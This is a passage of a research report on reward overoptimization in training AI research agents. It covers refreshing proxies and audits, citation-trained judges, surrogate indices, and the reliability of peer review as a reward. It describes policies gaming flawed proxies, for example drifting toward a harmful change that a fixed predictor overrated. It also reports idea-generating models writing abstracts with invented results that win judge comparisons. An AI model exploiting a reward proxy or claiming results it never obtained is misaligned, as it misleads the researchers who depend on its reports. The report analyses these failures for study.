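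A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't raise the true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. LM2LM doesn't use a distance penalty.

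### How much more data helps

Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that training may use up, σ the spread of true quality among the starting model's answers, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Then

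gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit depends on how many relevant answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question at hand. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by no more than σ × √(2 log N).

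The upper limit on the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, it is 3.3σ for a hundred comparisons and 4.5σ for ten thousand. The distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and training beyond that distance risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For all three sizes of proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M fitted the peak reward very well, far better than M or its square root did. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and a large model supplied the labels.

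The formula also assumes that whoever collects the comparisons chooses them without knowing which answers are good. LM2LM deliberately violates this assumption. Its records are also more informative than the formula assumes, because one result about an optimizer is evidence about every proposal that uses it. Targeted audits might therefore achieve more than the formula allows, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

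The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve of Gao and colleagues also describes the results of these methods.

### Refreshing the proxy during training

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the true reward rises by

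β × d × log k

Taken literally, the formula makes the peak k times as high and k times as far away. In the example above, four stages would raise the best true reward from 3.1 to about 12.4. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some number of stages, and they expect their curve to break down below some minimum distance. They also assume that α and β stay the same for every fresh proxy.

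Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found a smaller benefit in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where they repeated the process for four rounds with small models. Refreshing the proxy prevented the collapse that followed a single round, but improvement slowed after the third round and a little overoptimization always remained. The best results came from retraining the proxy on all the data collected so far and restarting the policy from its original state each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized.

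LM2LM keeps all its old records, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, but it does not restart the policy. Its progress slowed similarly. The autoregressive average rose from 10.85 at step 40 to 18.01 at step 64, fell to 17.06 at step 96, and reached 19.40 at step 128 after a fourth round of audits.

### When the records stay fixed

Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose predictor never got new records. To see how well each predictor was guiding training, they ran the policy's four proposals for all 60 autoregressive test cases at several points and compared the predicted advantages with the real ones:

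agreement = Σ(predicted × real) / √(Σ predicted² × Σ real²)

The result is 1 if the two sets of advantages are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Predictor with fixed records | Step 16 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of predicted and real advantages | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| Pairs of proposals in the right order | 72% | 37% |
| Reinforced proposals that were worse than their group's average | 18% | 55% |

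By the end, the predictor was right less than half the time, so training pushed the policy in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected of an uninformative predictor because training removes the proposals that the predictor correctly rates low and multiplies those it wrongly rates high, so a high rating among the remaining proposals becomes a sign of error.

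With updated records, agreement stayed between 0.50 and 0.71, and the predictor still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. The two policies had diverged by then, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, so Lin and colleagues also scored the proposals that LM2LM made at step 96 with both sets of records. Accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, which shows that updating the records itself improved accuracy.

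The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The two versions followed the same procedure up to step 16, yet at that point 18% of reinforced proposals were below average in one and at least 30% in the other. Training runs can presumably differ that much by chance, and the reported margins of error cover only differences between test cases.

One NanoChat change, which alters the number of tokens the optimizer processes before each network update, shows how the decline happens. None of the 100 original records covered this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of +0.7 to +1.25 when the real value was about −1.46. Early on, about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals used it in both versions. With fixed records, the share reached 79% by step 64.

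In LM2LM, the first round of audits included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then scored the change at −1.66. The share of the policy's proposals with the change kept rising, to 45% at step 24, before falling to 8% by step 64. At step 96, LM2LM's average on the NanoChat test cases was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the version with fixed records. The audits prevented most of the damage but didn't teach the policy to improve NanoChat.

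### Choosing which proposals to audit

There is a theoretical case for concentrating audits on the highest-scoring answers. A policy trained with a distance penalty of weight w ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score / w). With w = 0.1, an answer that scores 1.0 gets about 150 times the boost of one that scores 0.5. Mistakes among low-scoring answers hardly matter, because the policy seldom gives those answers.

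*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a proxy's ranking errors affect training. A proxy that reverses the order of the best answers can appear to work early in training and then cause a collapse. One that ranks the top 10% correctly comes close to the ideal result after a moderate amount of training, even if it misgrades everything else. The paper assumes that a proxy's error depends only on an answer's true quality, the same doubtful assumption as in WMRL's second theorem.

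Lin and colleagues compared three ways of spending 100 runs beyond the original records:

| Extra 100 records | Autoregressive average |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals, in three rounds during training | 17.06 |
| Random past experiments, available from the start | 14.76 |
| Random proposals, in three rounds during training | 10.84 |

They attribute the advantage of auditing top-rated proposals to timing, because these audits test a change just as training is about to reinforce it, whereas random audits may miss it. The first round of random audits included no example of the harmful NanoChat change, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second round, after step 40. The policy again took time to adjust, and the change's share of NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at step 48. NanoChat accounts for five of the 40 training tasks, so a change in 30% of its proposals appears in about 4% of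 all proposals, and a random batch of 31 has roughly a 30% chance of missing it.

The last row is harder to explain, because fresh evidence about the policy's own proposals should be more useful than old evidence about other people's. A single misleading record seems to explain most of the result. The first random round included an OLMo-3 proposal that replaced the model's local attention with another way of combining tokens, and this lowered the loss on its own training task by 1.43%. The predictor then began to reward the change, and by step 96 the change made up 53% of the policy's proposals on the OLMo-3 test cases, where it made models worse by 16.4 on average.

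With random audits, the average on those 29 cases fell to −6.37, compared with 7.39 with top-rated audits. This accounts for all of the gap between the overall averages, which were 17.06 with top-rated audits and 10.84 with random ones. On the other 31 cases, random audits did slightly better, averaging about 26.9 against 26.1. If the OLMo-3 proposals with the bad change had done as well as the rest, the overall average for random audits would have been about 16.3, above the 14.76 from random past experiments.

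The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the order of the three methods. Having extra records from the start has some advantages, since they improve the predictor from the first step and most are from experiments that test one type of change at a time. But because of a large accident in one of the runs, we can't tell from the comparison how much these advantages matter.

The accident does show a strength of top-rated audits. Once a lucky result had raised the predictor's rating of the OLMo-3 change, proposals using it would have moved to the top of the ranking, and the next round would probably have tested the change again. Random audits were unlikely to retest it. If a round of 38 audits is spread evenly over the tasks, about seven are for OLMo-3, and a change found in a tenth of OLMo-3 proposals appears in fewer than one of those seven on average.

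### What top-rated audits leave unseen

Auditing only the top-rated changes corrects overestimates but not underestimates. An overrated change rises in the ranking, where an audit exposes the error. When the predictor underrates a change, training makes that change rarer and no audit ever selects it, so there is no new result to correct the estimate. The policy can therefore settle on decent ideas and miss a better one that the predictor underrated from the start.

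Random audits of the policy's own proposals only partly solve this, because they cannot include ideas that the policy has stopped proposing. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about chatbot training, where ordinary sampling may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a very small probability. The paper discusses methods that try to find such answers by rewarding uncertain ones. LM2LM's bonus for rare types of change has a similar purpose. Proposals with a positive predicted gain also earn an extra bonus for novelty in the batches from which audits are chosen. Neither bonus helps a change that the predictor rates as very likely to fail.

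Other methods choose what to label based on the predictor's uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs that are nearly tied, because these are the most ambiguous. This makes sense for building an accurate predictor, but in research it could use expensive audits to decide which of two poor proposals is worse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses an adjustable weight to split queries between high-scoring answers and the most uncertain comparisons. A developer could divide an audit budget in the same way.

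Elaborate selection isn't always worth the extra effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with a method based on uncertainty and predicted margins, under the same budget. It suggests that when the candidates come from a strong current policy, even a random choice among them is informative. The paper doesn't test selecting top-rated proposals, so it doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, but it is a reason to include random audits in any comparison.

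Random audits also measure the predictor's accuracy on proposals it doesn't rate highly, which affects every group-relative update. Audits of the highest-rated proposals reveal little about this accuracy, because those proposals include the ones with the largest errors in their favor. Lin and colleagues could trace the fixed predictor's decline only because they ran about 240 separate test proposals at each checkpoint, more than the 200 experiments used to train the policy.

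## Citations as a delayed reward

The predictors described so far learned from results that a computer could measure within hours or days. It takes years to learn whether other researchers find a piece of work useful, but older papers already have citation records. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns these records into a reward, using a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The method first trains a judge model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then uses the judge's verdicts to train a second model to propose research ideas.

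### From citation counts to pairs

Raw citation counts are a poor way to compare papers, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite much more than others. Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to a large preprint archive by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 10 citations make a valid pair, but 10 and 4 do not because the gap is only 6 citations, and 100 and 80 do not because the gap is only 20% of the higher count.

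This produced 720,341 pairs, and the same paper can appear in several of them. About 83% of the pairs come from physics and 10% from computer science. Labeling them took almost no extra work because the citations already existed.

### Training the judge

The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them and predicts which has more citations. In group-relative training, the judge answers each question eight times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

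The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. A second test used 904 pairs from 2025, later than any of the training papers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models that Tong and colleagues trained.

| Model | Main test, untrained | Main test, trained | 2025 papers, untrained | 2025 papers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3 | 61.9 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
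| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |

The largest of these judges slightly outscored GPT-5.4, which reached 81.6% on the main test without this training. The main test is easier than the training data because the two citation counts in each test pair differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count.

As in the tests by Wen and colleagues, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of presentation, so a judge that always chooses the first paper scores zero. The smallest model scored 5.3%, which means it chose mostly by position, and much of its improvement may come from learning to ignore the order.

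The same caution applies, less strongly, to the larger models. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model was right in both orders on 69.7% of pairs. If it was right in one order on all the others, its accuracy in a single order was about 85%. Its 13-point gain may therefore reflect both better judgement and greater consistency. Consistency is still useful in a reward, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order adds noise.

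### Foresight and hindsight

On older papers, the judge can use hindsight. In one pair from 2015, it chose a paper on quantum algorithms partly because the method "has been implemented in numerous experimental platforms", which nobody could have known in 2015. The 2025 papers are a better test of foresight, but some could have been in the Qwen3 models' original training data, so Tong and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the papers released after those models. On these 194 pairs, training raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so hindsight does not explain the improvement.

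Training also improved the judge's accuracy on other measures of reception. The judge chose the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before training. But these pairs matched papers from the top tenth of submissions to a machine-learning conference with papers from the bottom tenth, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most, and their scores typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can separate very strong papers from very weak ones, but leaves open whether review scores predict citations among ordinary papers. Accuracy on Altmetric scores, which measure online attention, rose from 78.1% to 86.3%, so the judge may have learned something about popularity as well as quality.

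Two further tests checked whether the judge was relying on famous authors or fashionable topics. One used 541 pairs of papers written by the same computer scientist in the same quarter of a year, and the other used 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both, so neither factor fully explains the improvement. But reputation can affect a prediction even without an author's name. In a comparison between Google's report on Gemini 2.5 and a paper on a tool for extracting information from text, the judge chose the Gemini report and gave its "brand power" as a reason, which is a sound basis for predicting citations but not for judging research.

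The judge's training carries over to other fields to some extent. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained only on computer science improved on physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the judge trained on all the data gained 5.6 points, or only nine pairs.

### A win rate as the reward

A new idea has no citations, so the second stage relies on the judge alone. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It does this eight times for each paper. The judge then compares every idea with the seven others, which takes 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

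reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

An idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5 and this idea's advantage is +0.21. The eight ideas can't all tie, because each would need to win three and a half comparisons. Every group therefore gives some signal, unlike the groups described earlier in which every attempt fails. However, if all eight ideas are worthless, training still reinforces the ones that the judge prefers. The average reward also can't be used to track progress, because it never changes.

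Tong and colleagues used 4,000 starting papers. One pass through them produces 32,000 ideas and 112,000 comparisons, and a small language model, the 4-billion-parameter judge, makes all the comparisons. Carrying out all the ideas would take about 3.3 million hours at 103 hours each, the average in the study of unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used.

### Ideas that nobody carried out

After the policy was trained, three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared its ideas with those of the untrained policy and decided by majority vote. Tong and colleagues also trained a policy with an untrained judge as its reward. The table gives win rates against the untrained policy, which had 30 billion parameters.

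| Judge used as the reward | Starting papers from January–July 2025 | Starting papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The policy with the citation-trained judge also did about as well at proposing ideas as the three models that served as evaluators. It won 54.2% of comparisons with them on average, up from 30.3% before training.

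Tong and colleagues describe the winning ideas as having higher potential impact. But the evaluators, like the judge during training, were asked which paper would have the higher citation count if both appeared at the same time. The test therefore shows that a policy trained to score well on one model's citation forecasts also scores well on those of three other models. A bias shared by all four models, such as favoring broad claims about a popular topic, would raise the win rate whether or not the ideas were good.

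Tong and colleagues report that their evaluators' majority vote is right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but those papers describe work that someone has done. The policy is instructed to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and the published examples report results that nobody obtained. One proposes a new reward for training language models and announces better performance in mathematics, programming and science. Gemini 3 Pro gave "better-branded" as one reason for preferring this idea. The untrained policy also invents results, so training did not cause this. But the reward does nothing to discourage it, and a policy could win more comparisons just by claiming more impressive results.

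The citation labels don't explain most of the improvement either. On the earlier papers, training with the untrained judge raised the win rate 23 points above the 50% expected for two equally good policies. That was 73% of the gain with the citation-trained judge, compared with 62% on the later papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added 8.5 points on the earlier papers and 12.5 on the later ones. With 200 starting papers in each test, the 8.5-point difference is barely outside the range of chance.

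Even these points may not come from knowledge of citations. The untrained 4-billion-parameter judge met the two-order rule on only 58.1% of pairs, so the order of presentation probably decided many of its verdicts. Training on any reliable set of comparisons might have made the judge more consistent and the reward less noisy. A judge trained on another label, such as which of two ideas worked when someone tried it, would help to separate the effect of consistency from that of citation knowledge.

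Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas are untested and suggest carrying some out. At the same 103 hours per idea, comparing 100 ideas from the trained policy with 100 from the untrained one would take about 20,600 hours, and the win rate would still have a margin of error of about 10 points.

### What a citation window misses

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it can ever be expected to receive, but a label can only use the citations so far. For the 2025 papers, they took the counts from July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. Matching by date gives both papers in a pair the same amount of time, but a paper that starts slowly is still at a disadvantage. In this invented example, the two papers have the following citations in each year:

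| Paper | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total after 2 years | Total after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

After two years, the pair passes even the main test's stricter thresholds, and A is labeled as better. After five years, B has more citations and is still gaining them.

Late recognition may be rare. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* finds that very few psychology papers become highly cited after the period that citation studies usually cover. But the labelling errors all favour papers that find an audience quickly, so adding more pairs would not correct them. A policy trained on these labels would learn to avoid work that few people are ready to use yet, which may include the start of a new line of research.

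Delay also makes the judge hard to correct. With an archive of old papers, the judge can score a new idea in seconds, so the policy doesn't have to wait for its first reward. But if the policy learns to write ideas that the judge overrates, the citations that would expose the error are years away, and ideas that nobody publishes will never receive any. Lin and colleagues could correct their predictor during training by running the policy's latest proposals. Tong and colleagues' judge stays fixed while the policy trains, and the test on 2025 papers covers only work that human researchers chose to publish.

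### Estimating a late outcome from early measures

Economists face a similar delay when they evaluate public programmes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a forecast of the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The older set records both the early measures and the late outcome, and the researchers use it to learn how the two are related:

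surrogate index = expected late outcome, given the early measures and background characteristics

The newer set comes from an experiment that is too recent for the late outcome to be known. The researchers calculate the index for each participant and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues tested a surrogate index on a completed Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. Over nine years, the programme in Riverside raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The effect in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so anyone who assumed it would last would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The surrogate index used data from the same six quarters, along with records from three other places that showed how early employment relates to later employment. It gave an estimate of 6.1 points,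 but only 1.1 when it was built from the first quarter's data alone.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, describes a simpler version that multiplies an early effect by a conversion factor. For research, an index could combine first-year citations with other early signs, such as how many groups have reused the method, using weights estimated from older papers.

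The key assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that if a forecast of the late outcome already uses the early measures and background characteristics, adding whether someone received the treatment must not improve it. In the job-training example, two similar people with the same employment record over six quarters must have the same prospects, even if only one of them was in the programme. A second assumption, comparability, is that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the old data and the new. The method also requires a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, which random assignment provides.

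These assumptions cannot be tested with the two sets of data alone. Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy only because they also had the nine-year results for Riverside, and it clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data. They also prove that if surrogacy fails and neither the outcome nor the violation is bounded, the data are consistent with any value of the true effect.

### When the early measures become the target

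Surrogacy is especially doubtful when a policy is trained to raise the index. Suppose that older papers follow this rule:

later citations = 3 × first-year citations + 10 × groups that reuse the method

Later citations are those from the second year to the tenth. The policy's usual paper has 10 first-year citations and two groups that reuse its method. Training could change its papers in two ways:

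| Paper | First-year citations | Groups reusing it | Index | Actual later citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual paper | 10 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| With more careful experiments | 12 | 4 | 76 | 76 |
| With a more fashionable title | 25 | 2 | 95 | 50 |

A fashionable title raises the index but does nothing for the paper's later use. Older papers with 25 first-year citations and two reusing groups went on to receive 95 more citations on average, because early citations usually meant that the work was useful. The trained policy can now get early citations without producing useful work. Knowing that the policy wrote the paper therefore lowers the forecast from 95 to 50, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

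Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks predict sales if people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without sales. Athey and colleagues recommend adding another measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, and note that using several tests likewise reduces teaching to the test. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single safety benchmark barely helped on others. But training can also lead a policy to exploit weaknesses in the combined index.

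A hidden common cause can violate the assumption even if the treatment works entirely through the early measures. For example, a famous laboratory's papers may attract more citations both in the first year and later. An index that can't account for the laboratory will then overstate the effect of early citations on later ones, and so overestimate the benefit of any change that raises early citations. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme version, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases users' short-term engagement but makes them less likely to stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to extend the method to hidden causes.

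An index can still be a better target than the raw early measures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide whom to target, and later compared its forecasts with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from the actual effect. Targeting based on revenue in the first one to six months brought no detectable improvement over existing practice. But that system only chose who would receive a treatment, whereas a research policy can invent new proposals that exploit the index.

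Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices, each checked against long-term results from several programmes. If a policy is trained on an index, checking that index on the policy's papers would have to wait for the late outcomes, and the next version of the policy might need a new check.

### Citations and replicability

Even a perfect forecast of lifetime citations would be a flawed measure of quality. One reason is that scientists cite work mainly because it helps them persuade readers, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. A more direct test of whether citations track quality is to check whether findings that replicate attract more of them.

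*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers from three large replication projects, which covered leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate gained an average of 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, as Times Higher Education reported. In *Nature* and *Science* the difference was about 40 a year, though this rests on only 21 papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. Tong and colleagues require a gap of at least 8 citations for a training pair, so their method could label a paper that fails to replicate as the better one after a single year.

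Citations adjust slowly after a paper fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no change in the citation gap after a failed replication appeared, and only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, did find a decline, but it averaged only 14% over 14 years across 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate.

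The relationship differs between fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that, from 2013 to 2020, papers whose models could be reproduced received about 30% more citations. Reproducing a published model is usually a less demanding test than repeating an experiment, so the two results are compatible. Neither result covers physics or computer science, which account for over 90% of Tong and colleagues' pairs, so the size and even the direction of the bias in their labels are unknown.

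Replication results would be a better label than citations, but they are scarce even for prominent work. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. Experts' forecasts are quicker to collect. *Pandora's Box* (2021), a summary of replication research, reports that experts asked by the replication projects could predict well which findings would hold up.

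## Expert judgement as the reward

Citations and replications take years, but an expert can judge research as soon as it is finished. Academic conferences already collect such judgements on thousands of papers a year. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how much the verdict depends on who reviews the paper.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and each paper had at least three reviewers per committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment,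 in which the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The lottery figure is the share of papers, 2a(1 − a), on which two committees would disagree if each accepted a proportion a at random. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

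Agreement was much worse on the top papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance.

The 23.0% figure probably understates disagreement a little, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

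The conference has grown more than fivefold since 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become less consistent. Huang (*The Review Lottery*, 2026) looked for a trend in consistency at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, using reviews of about 36,000 papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR had no duplicate committees to compare, so Huang fitted a statistical model to the scores and simulated a second committee for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. These estimates may be too low, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%.

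### How often a verdict is wrong

Disagreement between committees doesn't directly show how often one of them is wrong. A simple model connects the two. Suppose every paper has a correct verdict, and each committee independently gets it wrong with probability e. The committees disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2 × e × (1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 23.0% gives an error rate e of about 13%, and 26.6% gives about 16%. A developer who used one committee's verdicts as training labels would therefore mislabel roughly one paper in seven.

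Most of the errors would be among the acceptances. With e at 13% and an acceptance rate of 22.7%, the model implies that about 13% of submissions deserve acceptance. A committee accepts most of these, or 11% of all submissions. It also wrongly accepts 13% of the much larger number of undeserving papers, which adds another 12%. About half of its acceptances are therefore wrong, compared with 2% of its rejections.

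Treating quality as a matter of degree is more realistic, because committees mostly err on borderline papers. Suppose that each committee's score is the paper's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and that the correct decision is to accept the best 22.7%. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. With that correlation, the model predicts 22% disagreement, close to the 23.0% that Beygelzimer and colleagues observed.

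| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Same error rate for every paper | Quality as a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 13% | 17% |
| Acceptances | 51% | 37% |
| Rejections | 2% | 11% |

The two models give similar totals, and in both, an acceptance is a much less reliable label than a rejection. Both assume that the committees' errors are independent. If the two committees make the same mistake, they agree, and the mistake doesn't appear in the data. "Wrong" here can therefore only mean different from what reviewers would think on average.

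### Adding more reviewers

For group-relative training, the order of the scores matters more than the verdict. The same correlation can be used to estimate how often reviewers would put two papers in the right order. Huang infers that NeurIPS papers usually had four reviewers in 2021, and that the scores of two single reviewers would then have a correlation of about 0.26. This number is the reliability of one reviewer. For the average of k reviewers,

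reliability = 0.26k / (1 + 0.26(k − 1))

and if scores are normally distributed,

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

| Reviewers per paper | Reliability | Pairs in the right order | Reviewing time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 67% | 0.9 hours |
| 4 | 0.58 | 78% | 3.5 hours |
| 8 | 0.74 | 83% | 7 hours |
| 16 | 0.85 | 87% | 14 hours |

The times assume 52.5 minutes per review, the average for short papers in a study described below. Increasing the number of reviewers from one to four raises accuracy by 11 points, while increasing it from eight to sixteen raises accuracy by only 4 points. Cortes and Lawrence also found diminishing returns when they simulated larger committees.

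These figures are for pairs drawn at random from all submissions. Several attempts by one policy at the same task will probably be closer in quality. If their quality varies half as much, four reviewers would order only 67% of pairs correctly, which is the table's figure for one reviewer.

### Random error and differences in taste

Cortes and Lawrence divide each review score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's usual generosity + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

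In about 6,000 scores, the estimated variance was 1.28 for agreed quality, 0.24 for reviewers' generosity and 1.27 for individual opinion. Generosity cancels out of the advantages if the same reviewer marks every attempt in a group. About half of the remaining variance comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

Reviewers disagree partly because of random errors, such as misreading a table, and partly because they value different things. Only the random errors average out over many reviewers.

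Suppose a policy makes two attempts at the robustness question from the start of this report. The first carefully tests an existing method, and the second proposes a new method but tests it loosely. Experts who put rigour first give the first attempt 8 and the second 5, while experts who put originality first give them 5 and 7.

| Share of the panel that puts rigour first | Careful test | New method |
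|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 6.4 |

With a thousand experts on the panel, these averages would be very precise, but the winner would still depend on which experts were chosen. The developer who chooses the panel is therefore also choosing what the policy is rewarded for.

The 2021 survey of committee chairs suggests that both kinds of disagreement are common. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and the committees hadn't really disagreed. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision after seeing the other reviews, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee was right. Some chairs may just have been reluctant to change their minds. However, in a parallel survey, even co-authors disagreed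 about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better. Careless reading is unlikely to explain this, since they presumably knew the papers well.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest asking reviewers for separate scores on clarity, rigour, significance and originality, then combining the scores using weights the organisers agree on. The organisers would still have to decide how much weight to give originality, but they would decide once and openly, instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

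Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees that accepted papers based on the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be useless. Cortes and Lawrence would rather reviewers made different mistakes from one another, so that no one kind of paper is always rejected. The same is true of a reward, because varied mistakes require more training examples but shared ones add bias.

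### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the review scores had predicted citations. They used the logarithm of the citation count to limit the influence of a few very famous papers.

| Papers | Number | Measure | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 414 | Quality score | 0.05 |
| Accepted | 414 | Reviewers' forecast of impact | 0.16 |
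| Accepted | 414 | Reviewers' confidence in their review | 0.25 |
| Rejected, later found online | 680 | Quality score | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to cite. Among rejected papers, higher scores were weakly associated with more citations. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

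Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. This may be too harsh. Most accepted papers had similar, high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, as the replication studies showed, and the conference did not ask reviewers to predict citations when scoring quality.

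Still, the result is consistent with the committees' failure to choose the same highlights. Expert marks may be a useful reward while most of a policy's work is poor, but become less useful as the policy improves and all its attempts reach a decent standard.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Some of the 2021 splits happened because one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work with much the same result. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered the papers fatally flawed. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

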